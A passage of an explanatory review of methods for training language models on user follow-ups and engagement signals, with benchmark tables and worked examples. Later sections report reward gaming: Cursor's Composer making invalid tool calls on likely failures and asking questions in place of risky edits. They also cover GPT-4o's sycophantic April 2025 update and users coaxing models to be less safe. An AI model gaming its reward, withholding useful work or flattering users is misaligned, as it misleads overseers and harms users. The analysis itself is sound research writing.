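| DRIFT: the model's new answers preferred to criticized ones | 51.06 | 43.79% | 41.49% |

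SPIN made the model much worse. The praised answers it used came from older versions of ChatGPT, and Wang and colleagues suggest that such a fixed set becomes outdated as the model changes. An answer that pleased someone in 2023 may be worse than what a newer model would write, so a positive label does not make it a good example to imitate.

DRIFT had the best WildBench score, but much of its gain on AlpacaEval 2 came from the first step, training on the 491 conversations. The model's length-controlled score was slightly higher after this step than after two rounds of DRIFT. Using all of the roughly 11,000 dissatisfied examples raised DRIFT's length-controlled score to 42.72%, only 0.66 points above the score after the first step, and its WildBench score to 51.69. A larger model with 14 billion weights also improved on WildBench, from 55.08 to between 57 and 59 depending on the setting.

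The criticized answers also came from an older chatbot, so DRIFT may have improved the model partly by moving it away from that chatbot's style, regardless of what users had complained about. The main comparison can't show whether this happened, because none of its methods used uncriticized answers from the same logs as negative examples.

### Predicting a satisfied reply

Another method doesn't need a real user's reaction to each answer. *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024) uses a language model to estimate how probable a satisfied reply would be. The researchers wrote 30 positive and 30 negative replies, such as "That makes perfect sense!" and "That makes no sense!". The score of an answer y to a request x is

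score = average log P(positive reply | x, y) − average log P(negative reply | x, y).

Suppose there is only one reply of each kind, and the model gives the positive reply a probability of 1 in 1,000 after answer A and the negative reply 1 in 10,000. The score for A is log 10 = 2.3. If the probabilities after answer B are 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 1,000, its score is log 0.2 = −1.6, so the method ranks A higher. People rarely write praise, but this lowers both scores by a similar amount, so it has little effect on the comparison.

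The method performed about as well as strong reward models on eight tests that compare answers and four that rate them. The researchers then had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write several answers to each request and trained it to prefer the highest-scoring one to the lowest. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 improved by 4.45%.

This approach assumes that the model has learned from conversations how people react to good and bad answers. Even if it has, predicting a reaction realistically may not show whether the answer is correct. If people usually thank a chatbot for a convincing wrong answer, a model that predicts their replies accurately will give that answer a high score.

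The model can also interpret real reactions to its own behaviour. Liu and colleagues cite *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024), in which a model plays a controlled game with a person and infers from the person's next move whether its last action was right. A game makes this easier because the players share a goal and have a limited set of moves. Liu and colleagues note that most such methods apply only to certain kinds of task.

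### Reactions within a longer task

When an agent has many exchanges with a user, a single reward at the end doesn't show which ones helped. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a reward for completing the task with a signal for whether each user reaction is positive or negative. The tasks include changing a flight booking and repairing a phone connection, and another language model plays the user.

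A reaction counts as +1 if the user confirms something, ends the conversation satisfied or provides information that the agent asked for. It counts as −1 if the user asks for clarification, challenges a solution or changes their mind, and as 0 if the reaction is vague. The software runs several attempts at the same task and compares each reaction with those at the same point in the other attempts. Every action the agent took since the user's previous message receives the reward

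A = A(outcome) + 0.5 · A(reaction),

where both terms measure how far the attempt was above or below the group's average, in standard deviations.

If all four attempts at a task fail, the outcome term is zero for each, so the agent learns nothing from ordinary training. But if two users confirmed the agent's second step and two challenged it, the reaction term is +1 for the confirmed steps and −1 for the challenged ones. This term is multiplied by 0.5, so the agent still receives a reward of 0.5 or −0.5 for that step.

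Over nine groups of test tasks, this raised the average success rate from 34.7% to 40.6% for a model with 8 billion weights, and from 42.5% to 52.7% for one with 14 billion. Each figure is an average of three training runs. Most of the gains came from two groups of telecom problems, which did not appear in the reinforcement learning data. Over the other seven, the average gain was 2.7 percentage points for the smaller model and 0.4 for the larger.

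Zhao and colleagues suggest that telecom tasks benefit because the user carries out some of the steps. If the agent asks the user to restart their phone, the user's next message shows whether that worked. But a user who asks for a refund may not be able to tell whether the agent followed the refund rules.

They also tested whether the reactions themselves mattered, using one training run of the smaller model for each version.

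| Reward | Average success | Success on telecom tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 34.70% | 30.26% |
| Outcome and reactions | 39.37% | 47.37% |
| Outcome and reactions shifted by one turn | 33.92% | 29.39% |
| Outcome and random reactions | 32.66% | 26.32% |
| Outcome and reversed reactions | 15.08% | 17.11% |

The benefit disappeared when the reactions were random or belonged to the wrong turn, which is good evidence that their content helped. But the simulated user supplied a hidden label for each reaction, so training avoided the errors that occur when classifying reactions in real chat logs. Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested the method with real users.

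### What polarity leaves out

Knowing that a follow-up is negative does not show which part of the answer failed. In KTO, r covers the whole answer, because the log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its words. If a user objects to the cream in a carbonara recipe, training also makes the correct instructions for the eggs and pasta less likely. Praise for recipes with similar instructions may correct this, but praise is scarce. Zhao and colleagues reduce the problem by assigning each reaction to one part of the conversation, but every action in that part still receives the same reaction reward.

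A negative label also doesn't distinguish a poor answer from a new request such as "make it vegan", so training with KTO can make the model less likely to produce a good recipe. Zhao and colleagues score a change of mind as −1, while acknowledging that the agent may not have caused it.

A negative follow-up also doesn't show whether other users would make the same complaint. Suppose 60 of 100 users who comment on an answer's length want it shorter and 40 want more detail. With its default settings, KTO makes the shorter answer more likely relative to the longer one for everybody. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that favouring the majority could make people's preferences more uniform, since the models people use influence what they prefer.

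The majority opinion among users who comment may differ from the majority opinion among all users. Suppose 1,000 people receive a detailed answer, which 900 like and 100 dislike. If 1% of the satisfied users praise it and 30% of the dissatisfied ones complain, the log contains 9 compliments and 30 complaints. Counting each compliment 15 times would correct this, giving a weighted total of 135 against 30. But on a topic where only one of the 900 satisfied users writes a compliment and there are still 30 complaints, the same weighting gives 15 against 30, and training would discourage an answer that 90% of users liked.

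## Training on what a follow-up says

A complaint such as "Carbonara has no cream in it. Use eggs." also includes what the user wanted instead, and two kinds of training use this information. In rewriting, a model revises the criticized answer to address the complaint, and the developer trains on the revised version. In self-distillation, the software calculates how the model would have changed each word of its old answer if it had seen the user's next message, so no new answer is needed.

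### Rewriting the criticized answer

A rewritten answer may be better because the rewriter used the complaint to fix the original, or only because the rewriter is a better model than the one that wrote the original. To separate these causes, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to each request whose original answer had drawn a complaint. They gave it the request, the criticized answer and the complaint for the first new answer, and only the request for the second. A reward model then compared the answers, once with the complaint added to the request and once with the request alone.

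The table shows how often the answer named first won, with 1,000 requests from each dataset.

| Comparison | LMSYS, complaint shown | LMSYS, complaint hidden | WildChat, complaint shown | WildChat, complaint hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch against the original | 81% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Rewrite against the original | 89% | 61% | 84% | 46% |
| Rewrite against from scratch | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |

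GPT-4o-mini's new answers usually beat the originals, which came from older chatbots. But its rewrites did not beat the answers it wrote from scratch, so most of the improvement seems to come from the better model.

The results with the complaint hidden are less damaging than they look. If a user asked for a pasta recipe and then wanted it vegan, a judge who sees only the first message has no reason to prefer the vegan version. The 48% is harder to explain this way, because the reward model's input included what the user had asked for. The rewriter may have kept too much of a poor original. The classifier may also have often mistaken ordinary messages for complaints, in which case GPT-4o-mini was revising answers to fit unrelated messages.

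Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B to imitate 20,000 new answers of each kind, and tested the models on the short questions of MT-Bench and the longer requests of WildBench. Each figure is an average of five training runs.

| Model and source of requests | MT-Bench, from scratch | MT-Bench, rewrites | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
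| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

The rewrites were better in three of the four MT-Bench comparisons and practically equal in the fourth. They were clearly worse in all four WildBench comparisons, where Vicuna fell below its score before training (26.0).

Liu and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because users state their wishes more fully in some requests than in others. By training on complaints, the model learns to guess wishes that the user didn't state at first. This may help with a short question, but WildBench requests usually spell out what the user wants, and a model that has learned to add unrequested detail may follow them less closely. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

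Complaints were also a poor guide to which requests are worth training on. For comparison, the researchers trained on answers generated from scratch for randomly chosen requests. On MT-Bench, Vicuna scored slightly higher when trained on the requests that had drawn complaints, while Mistral scored slightly lower. On WildBench, the random requests worked at least as well in every case.

### Rewriting for a particular user

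In Liu's experiments, the model learned to apply individual users' wishes to everyone. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the model information about the user who expressed the wish. They use a language model to summarize each user's past messages in up to five points, such as a liking for numbers and concrete evidence, and include this summary, which they call a persona, in the prompt during training. A model can then learn to write vegan recipes for people whose personas mention a vegan diet, without giving them to everyone else. A persona doesn't help with a one-time wish, such as a vegan recipe for a dinner guest.

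The rewriter is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is also the model they train, so no stronger model supplies the improvement. It revises an answer in light of the follow-up, without mentioning the follow-up or making the answer much longer unless the user asked for that. Training with DPO then favours the rewrite over the original. The loss for a pair has the same form as in pairwise ranking,

−log σ(β(r(rewrite) − r(original))),

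where r measures, as in KTO, how much more likely training has made an answer, except that the model now also sees the persona. The loss starts at 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the rewrite and halves that of the original, the loss falls to 0.22 for β = 1.

Jin and colleagues measured the effect of the feedback by repeating the procedure with answers that Llama wrote from scratch. For the user test in the table below, OpenAI's model o3 received the personas of 100 WildChat users and judged whether each user would prefer the new answer or ChatGPT's original one. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult requests from chatbot users.

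| Training | User test | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
| Answers from scratch | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Rewrites based on feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |

The feedback added 5.7 percentage points on the user test but only about one point or less on the general benchmarks. Most of the improvement in all three columns occurred without the feedback. When the researchers also put the persona in the prompt during the user test, the advantage over answers from scratch grew to 7.6 points. This suggests the feedback mainly helps the model suit individual users.

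The method also depends heavily on a reward model to select the data. Jin and colleagues discard any rewrite that the reward model scores below the original, then apply further quality filters. Training improved the result on the user test by 23.4 points with these filters but only 2.5 points without them, so the raw complaints were of little use on their own.

Ten participants who compared 50 answers each also preferred the trained model, choosing it over the untrained Llama 72.6% of the time. But they did not compare it with the model trained on answers from scratch, so this result can't show how much the complaints contributed.

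Jin and colleagues define feedback broadly. GPT-4o classified the user messages in WildChat and labelled 26.5% of them as further attempts at the same request that included feedback. One user asked what wearing a hood signified culturally in a fictional world, and then how the different social classes there viewed it. The researchers count the second question as feedback on the first answer, although the user may have been satisfied with that answer and curious to know more. Training on this example teaches the model to answer the second question before the user asks it.

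To avoid training on ChatGPT's writing, the researchers replaced its answers with new ones from Llama but kept the users' messages, so the follow-ups in the training pairs respond to answers that are no longer there. For example, one user had asked for a 2,000-word essay and then wrote "i said 2000 + word". The complaint was about ChatGPT's essay, but the training pair attaches it to Llama's, which may have had a different length. The reward model's filter may have removed some of these mismatches, which could be one reason the filter mattered so much.

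Jin and colleagues simulated users for mathematics because no public collection of real mathematics conversations was available. Each simulated user saw a wrong solution and said only which step contained the error, as in "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users always located the error correctly because their comments came from a dataset in which people had checked every step. Real users are less reliable, and the experiment did not compare the rewrites with solutions written from scratch.

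### Using the follow-up as hindsight

Rewriting produces a whole new answer, including changes that have nothing to do with the complaint. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* keeps the old answer and works out which parts of it the follow-up speaks against. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After the user has replied, the same model receives the original request again, this time with the reply added as a future message that should guide its answer. It doesn't write anything. The software only reads off how probable each token of the old answer would now be, and compares this with its probability before:

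Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)],

where x is the conversation up to the request, yᵢ the i-th token of the answer and o the user's follow-up. If the follow-up makes a token less probable, Aᵢ is negative and training discourages that token. If it makes the token more probable, training encourages it.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and asks for a "YES or NO" answer. The model replies, "YES, water is wet." and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

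| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with the complaint | Aᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.77 | +0.10 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| wet | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

Nearly all of the correction falls on the comma, because the model should have stopped there. After the comma, the rest of the sentence is highly predictable whether or not the complaint is in the context. Training therefore makes the comma much less likely after "YES" and makes the answer more likely to end there. KTO would have treated the whole answer as bad and made "YES" less likely too.

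The update uses the same policy gradient as Cursor's Tab model, except that each token has its own reward Aᵢ. Distillation means training one model to imitate another. This method is called self-distillation because the model imitates a version of itself that is given the follow-up.

A change of subject has little effect. In one illustration, a user asks for an email to a teammate and then for the product of 27 and 4. The second message gives the model no reason to change the email, so the values of Aᵢ stay close to zero. When the user instead asks for a more formal version, informal words such as "Hey" and "Quick" get strongly negative values.

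But the method has the same problem as WildFeedback when a follow-up adds a new condition. If a user asks for a vegan version of a pasta recipe, that request makes "bacon" less probable, so training discourages bacon in pasta recipes for all users.

The researchers tested self-distillation on about 50,000 interactions, each consisting of a request, an answer and a follow-up. They took these from the conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected from WildChat for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. They also tested it on an equally large random sample of WildChat conversations. In the table, IFEval measures whether a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge. The Arena-Hard scores come from a newer version of the test and can't be compared with those of Jin and colleagues.

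| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B before | After | Qwen3-8B before | After, selected conversations | After, random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

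Trained on the selected conversations, Qwen3-8B improved on every test. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained much more on AlpacaEval 2 but got worse on Arena-Hard's hard prompts, which cover mathematics and coding. The researchers think a weaker model is less able to work out what a follow-up implies about the earlier answer. Two versions of Olmo3-7B improved by at most 1.8 points on any test.

The answers in these conversations came from older versions of ChatGPT, so the gains might have come from imitating those answers. The researchers ruled this out by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B directly on the same answers, which cut its AlpacaEval 2 score from 37.9 to 18.9. They did not try follow-ups taken from other conversations, so part of the gain from self-distillation could be a general effect of prompting the model to consider what a user might say next. Zhao and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their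 agents and found that the content of the reactions mattered.

### What the hindsight score measures

The researchers also offer a theoretical reason to expect self-distillation to make users happier. It rests on two assumptions that they describe as idealized. They first assume that people choose their next message according to how much they value the conversation that it leads to:

p(o | x, y) ∝ p(o | x) · exp(r(x, y, o)),

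where r is the value to the user and p(o | x) describes what people tend to write after the request x in general. This is the choice formula from the section on theory, with some messages more common than others to begin with. The other assumption is that a model that has seen the follow-up updates its beliefs exactly as Bayes' rule requires:

π(y | x, o) ∝ π(y | x) · p(o | x, y).

Under these assumptions, the log-ratio for a whole answer, averaged over the follow-ups that users might write, is

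r(x, y) − log Z(x, y),

where r(x, y) is the average value of the answer to the user, and Z(x, y) is the average of exp(r(x, y, o)) over the messages people generally write after x. The researchers conclude that self-distillation can be interpreted as maximizing the user's hidden reward, up to the second term.

That term can matter because it also depends on the answer. Suppose a user values one answer at 5 and another at 1, regardless of what they write next. For the better answer, Z is e⁵, so the score is 5 − 5 = 0. For the worse one, the score is 1 − 1 = 0. The method can't distinguish the two answers because the user would write the same messages after both. Even under ideal assumptions, it provides information about an answer only to the extent that the answer changes what the user says.

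Language models also don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, as the researchers acknowledge, and users may not choose their messages so carefully. The benchmark results are therefore better evidence for the method than the derivation is.

### Learning while people use the system

Self-distillation can also update the model during use, after each reply. In one experiment, Qwen3-4B summarized posts for a simulated user who wanted short, casual texts for beginners. Its summaries beat those of the untrained model over 85% of the time after 50 interactions and over 95% of the time after 200. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new ones.

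This was an easy test, because one language model, Qwen3-8B, both played the user and judged the results, using the same description of the user's preferences in both roles. Its instructions as judge were to ignore factual accuracy. The simulated user also commented on every answer, while a real user might say nothing for 20 answers and then complain about something else.

Adapting quickly is also risky because some users praise a chatbot for breaking its safety rules. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* warns that self-distillation does not by itself distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. A persistent user could gradually train it to be less safe.

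*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) applies similar ideas to personal agents that learn while people use them. It collects repeated requests, corrections and explicit feedback, and derives an evaluative and a directive signal from each reaction. Separate servers handle this work and the training, so the agent can keep responding.

### Whether automatic judges miss the benefit

In September 2026, Don-Yehiya and colleagues proposed an explanation for Liu and colleagues' disappointing results. They argue that complaints do help a model fix its answers, but that the automatic judges used to compare answers don't detect the improvement.

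Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, revised answers with and without the complaint. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, first checked whether each revision had dealt with the complaint. Later, it chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the complaint. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases from real conversations.

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint dealt with, when the model had not seen it | 70% | 26% |
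| Complaint dealt with, when the model had seen it | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the revision made without the complaint | 55.4% | 51.8% |
| Judge preferred the revision made with the complaint | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Judge preferred the revision made with the complaint, in cases where only that one had dealt with it | 34.0% | 54.0% |

The complaint helped both models, but the judge more often preferred the revisions made without it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the judge is biased against feedback.

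The best evidence for this comes from their experiments with planted errors. They took correct answers to difficult questions and had a language model insert one mistake in each. In one example, it removed the condition from a command to delete inactive user accounts, so the command would delete every account. A simulated user then pointed out the mistake and how to fix it. This raised the share of repaired answers from 86.3% to 95.6% for the larger model, and from under half to about 80% for the smaller one. Even a reply of just "wrong" raised the share by about 3 percentage points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller one.

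When the judge compared an intact answer with its damaged copy, it chose the intact one at least 96.6% of the time. In the 205 cases where the larger model had repaired the mistake only with the user's help, the judge chose the repaired version over the revision made without feedback just 54.6% of the time. It could evidently detect a mistake when nothing else differed, but often missed it when the revisions also differed in other ways. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, which seem to have influenced its choices.

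The judge was also more likely to miss mistakes that a model would find hard to fix. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the smaller model's revisions, it chose the repaired answer 87.7% of the time if the mistake could be fixed without the feedback, and 72.2% of the time if the feedback was needed. This is a problem for anyone who uses a language model to test whether users know something that the model doesn't.

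The results from real conversations are less convincing than those from planted errors, where following the correction is the same as repairing the answer. In real conversations, a revision counts as a success if it does what the complaint demanded. A model that sees the complaint therefore has an advantage over one that has to guess, for example, that the user wanted a shorter answer. The rise from 70% to 89% shows that the model can follow a correction, but not that the answer improved in any other way.

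The check was also unreliable on real conversations, where its agreement with human annotators was κ = 0.24. If the annotators and the model each considered 80% of the complaints resolved, they would agree in 76% of cases, against 68% by chance. Random mistakes would tend to shrink the measured difference between revisions made with and without the complaint, but a judge that credits any visible attempt to follow the complaint would exaggerate it.

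The comparison between revisions has the opposite problem, because the judge doesn't know what the user asked for. For the 34.0% in the table, every case where the judge preferred the other revision or called a tie counts as a mistake. If the complaint was about a personal preference, the judge may have been right to ignore it. The checklist Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4 was meant to solve the same problem.

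This also limits how much of the earlier result the explanation covers. Leaving the complaint out of the judge's input could explain why rewrites won only 19% of the comparisons in which Liu and colleagues did so. But rewrites still won only 48% when the reward model's input included the complaint. That reward model was older and may have had a similar bias toward style, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not test it. They also trained no models, so their experiments don't show why training on rewrites lowered the WildBench scores.

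A better test of whether the feedback helped the people who complained would be to have them choose between the two revisions without knowing which was which. Outsiders struggle with this task. The researchers in the 2026 study gave up on human comparisons because their annotators found the answers too long and the subjects too varied.

### Complaints that apply to one user

A revision that satisfies the person who complained may still be bad training data for a model that serves everyone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used only the 47.9% of complaints that their model classified as applying to everyone, so their results on real conversations cover only these more general complaints.

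This selection strongly affects what a model learns. Suppose a developer collects 100 complaints, 48 of which would apply to everyone. If the larger model's 19-point gain holds for these, the feedback will fix about nine more general faults. The other 52 complaints are requests for something that only some people want. If the model follows 89% of them, the training data will contain 46 answers with a changed recipe, tone or length that may not suit anyone else.

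Neither self-distillation nor Liu's rewriting removes such complaints. A persona is one way to learn from them without imposing one user's wishes on others. Jin and colleagues found that people differ enough for this to matter. Among 5,000 WildChat users, 36.0% seemed to prefer concise answers and 49.9% long and informative ones. The researchers inferred these preferences from users' messages, so they know least about people who rarely say what they want.

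### Users who leave without a follow-up

All of these methods require a follow-up from the user. The researchers dropped about 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 conversations available for self-distillation because they ended after the first answer.

Many of those 6,000 probably came from users who did reply to the answer. Shi and colleagues had built the collection from conversations with several messages and cut each one off at the answer that the user reacted to. If the user complained about the first answer, the cut removed the complaint and left only the request and that answer. Users who really left after one answer were never in the collection. Even among the longer conversations, only 12.8% contained a recognizable sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction.

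Longer conversations also end with an answer that gets no reply. Of the messages that Jin and colleagues sorted, 27% were opening requests. Every conversation has one opening request and one last answer, so if the chatbot answered every message, about 27% of its answers received no reply. These include the answers that finally gave people what they needed and the ones that made them give up. Only 1.25% of the messages contained praise, which the researchers attribute to satisfied users often ending the conversation.

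Training on follow-ups can make responses worse when dissatisfied users leave without replying. Suppose 100 people read the same explanation of a medical test. Fifty find it clear and leave, forty find it too technical and leave, and ten with medical training ask for more detail. A rewriter would add detail, and self-distillation would favour technical words. Both would make the explanation worse for the forty who already found it too technical, and a larger log with the same mix of users would not correct the error.

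Jin and colleagues have a second method for requests without a follow-up. Llama writes 64 answers to the request, a reward model ranks them using the user's persona, and training favours the highest-ranked answer over the lowest. This method scored 51.3% on the user test, against 47.9% when the reward model had no persona. The persona comes from what the user wrote on other occasions, so the method still doesn't use the lack of a follow-up as a signal. The researchers also kept only users who had at least three conversations and gave meaningful feedback, which excludes anyone who tried the chatbot once and never returned.

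## What happens when a system is optimized for user behaviour

Methods that learn from follow-up messages can't use answers that get no reply. One way around this is to reward the system whenever people write back. Researchers and companies have directly rewarded systems for this and other kinds of user behaviour, and some have checked what else changed in the systems' answers.

### Rewarding replies

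Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, worked with BlenderBot, a chatbot that Meta had opened to the public for casual conversation. Their log from August 2022 to January 2023 contained 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot and as many from users.

The researchers labelled each of BlenderBot's messages by what the user did next. Under the simplest rule, a message was good if the user replied at all. Other rules required a reply of at least 5 words, a reply of at least 20 words, or a reply of at least 5 words that a program classified as positive or joyful. For each rule, a classifier learned to predict the label from the conversation so far and the bot's message. The software then generated 20 candidate messages and chose the one the classifier scored highest, so BlenderBot's weights never changed.

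Five crowdworkers compared each chosen message with BlenderBot's usual one. GPT-3.5 labelled the messages for undesirable behaviour, and its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time. In the table, the lead is the share of comparisons the chosen message won minus the share it lost.

| What the classifier predicted | Lead over the usual message | Controversial | Unfriendly | Asks for information |
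|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (usual BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| Any reply | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| A reply of at least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| A positive or neutral reply of at least 5 words | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
| A positive reply of at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
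| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Only the leads for replies of at least 20 words and for joyful replies were significant at the 5% level. As a control, Pang and colleagues also chose the candidate to which BlenderBot assigned the highest probability, which gave a lead of 3 points.

Optimizing for any reply brought no improvement and produced the highest share of controversial messages. Pang and colleagues suggest that such messages may provoke users into replying again. The percentages are all multiples of half a point, which suggests 200 messages per row. If so, the rise in controversial messages from 17% to 24.5% is about 1.9 times its standard error, and chance could explain it. The fall to 8.5% when optimizing for joyful replies is about 2.6 times its standard error, which is stronger evidence.

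Optimizing for any of the signals also made the bot ask for information more often, and a question is an easy way to get a reply. For three of the signals, including joyful replies, the share of off-topic questions rose from 3% to 8%.

Avoiding controversy also has a drawback. Pang and colleagues point out that a chatbot trained this way may steer away from serious matters, such as a user's anger about an injustice. They also didn't test the new versions with users, so the experiment can't show whether people would have replied more often.

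### Longer conversations and returning users

Chai Research runs an app that lets people chat with characters who act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a 30-day A/B test in which the company's new users talked to one of four versions of the same chatbot. One version had no reward model. In each of the other three, a small reward model chose which of several candidate messages to send.

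The first reward model predicted whether the conversation would continue, the second whether the user would *not* press the retry button, and the third whether both would be true. The table shows changes relative to the version without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retries | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
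| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

Rewarding continuation produced the longest conversations but the smallest rise in retention (the share of users still active on a given day after their first conversation). A company that chose among these versions by conversation length would have picked the one that kept the fewest users. The difference in retention between the last two versions is close to their margins of error, so the benefit of combining the signals is less certain.

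The result may have occurred because a retry concerns a particular message, while a conversation can end for reasons unrelated to the response, such as the user's bus arriving. But the version trained on continuation reduced retries just as much as the one trained on retries, so fewer retries alone can't explain why more people came back.

Retention does not measure whether users are glad they came back, whether the chatbot's answers are true, or how the app affects the rest of a user's life. Someone who returns because they enjoy the conversations counts the same as someone who returns out of habit or loneliness and would rather stop. Irvine and colleagues regard retention as the overall measure of engagement, which is reasonable for an entertainment company, but they did not ask the users in this test whether they were satisfied.

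The figures are also relative. If 10 of every 100 users in the comparison group were still active on day 30, a 30.3% increase would mean about 13 of every 100. The preprint is a draft, with an "X" in place of several numbers.

In a separate test, Chai delayed the chatbot's replies. One extra second shortened conversations by 3.01% and two seconds by 6.10%, although the replies were no worse. This supports the earlier caution about Cursor's A/B test, in which Composer became faster while complaints fell.

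Chai also tried explicit feedback as a reward. The app asks users to rate 5% of messages from one to four stars, and 84.3% of the rated messages receive all four. A reward model that predicted ratings of at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.81%, but one that predicted four stars lengthened them by only 1.24%, within the margin of error. Avoiding poor messages seemed to help more than aiming for the top rating. But the test compared the models only by conversation length, so it doesn't show that four-star messages are no better for users.

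### Loopholes in Cursor's training

Chai kept the chatbot unchanged and only chose among its messages, whereas Cursor repeatedly changes its model's weights in response to what users do.

Jain reports no gaming of the reward for Tab, Cursor's autocompletion feature. The reward Cursor uses is more complicated than the 0.75 and −0.25 of the simplified example, because it also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code. Cursor trained Tab directly for acceptance, so the higher acceptance rate shows that the optimization worked, but it doesn't show whether developers ended up with better code.

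Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in which Composer, Cursor's coding agent, found a loophole. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count against it. Cursor closed the loophole by including the invalid calls as negative examples.

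The second concerned clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. If an edit scores 1 point when the user keeps it and −1 when the user rejects it, an edit with a 40% chance of being kept is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average. If a question scores 0, asking one therefore gives a higher expected reward than making the edit. The simplified reward for Tab creates the same incentive deliberately, because autocomplete should stay silent when its confidence is low. But a developer who asks an agent to fix a bug eventually needs the edit.

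Composer began to ask questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Jackson and colleagues write that the incentive never reversed, so the decline would have continued. Cursor noticed the decline by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward.

This kind of gaming may not show up in the rate of dissatisfied follow-ups, because a user who answers a polite question has not complained. It could even improve the share of code that users keep. Suppose Composer makes 60 safe edits, of which users keep 54, and 40 risky ones, of which they keep 20, for a total of 74%. If Composer asks questions instead of making the risky edits, the share rises to 90%, but users get 20 fewer useful edits.

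Cursor's published A/B results don't include the number of edits, which would show this. Real users may be harder to fool than a simulation, as Jackson and colleagues argue, but in these two cases users' reactions went into the reward that Composer was exploiting, and Cursor's engineers had to work out what was wrong with it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users may not object to a fault they find pleasant. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

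The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI wrote in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum.

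Thumbs ratings are explicit feedback, so this was not simply a case of training on implicit signals. OpenAI turned to usage data later, when it compared versions before the release. The public record comes partly from the company and partly from the press. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

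| Evidence | Type | Role in the update | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Explicit | A reward in training, and a measure in A/B tests | OpenAI |
| Choices between two answers | Explicit | A measure in A/B tests | OpenAI |
| Usage patterns, not specified further | Implicit | A measure in A/B tests | OpenAI |
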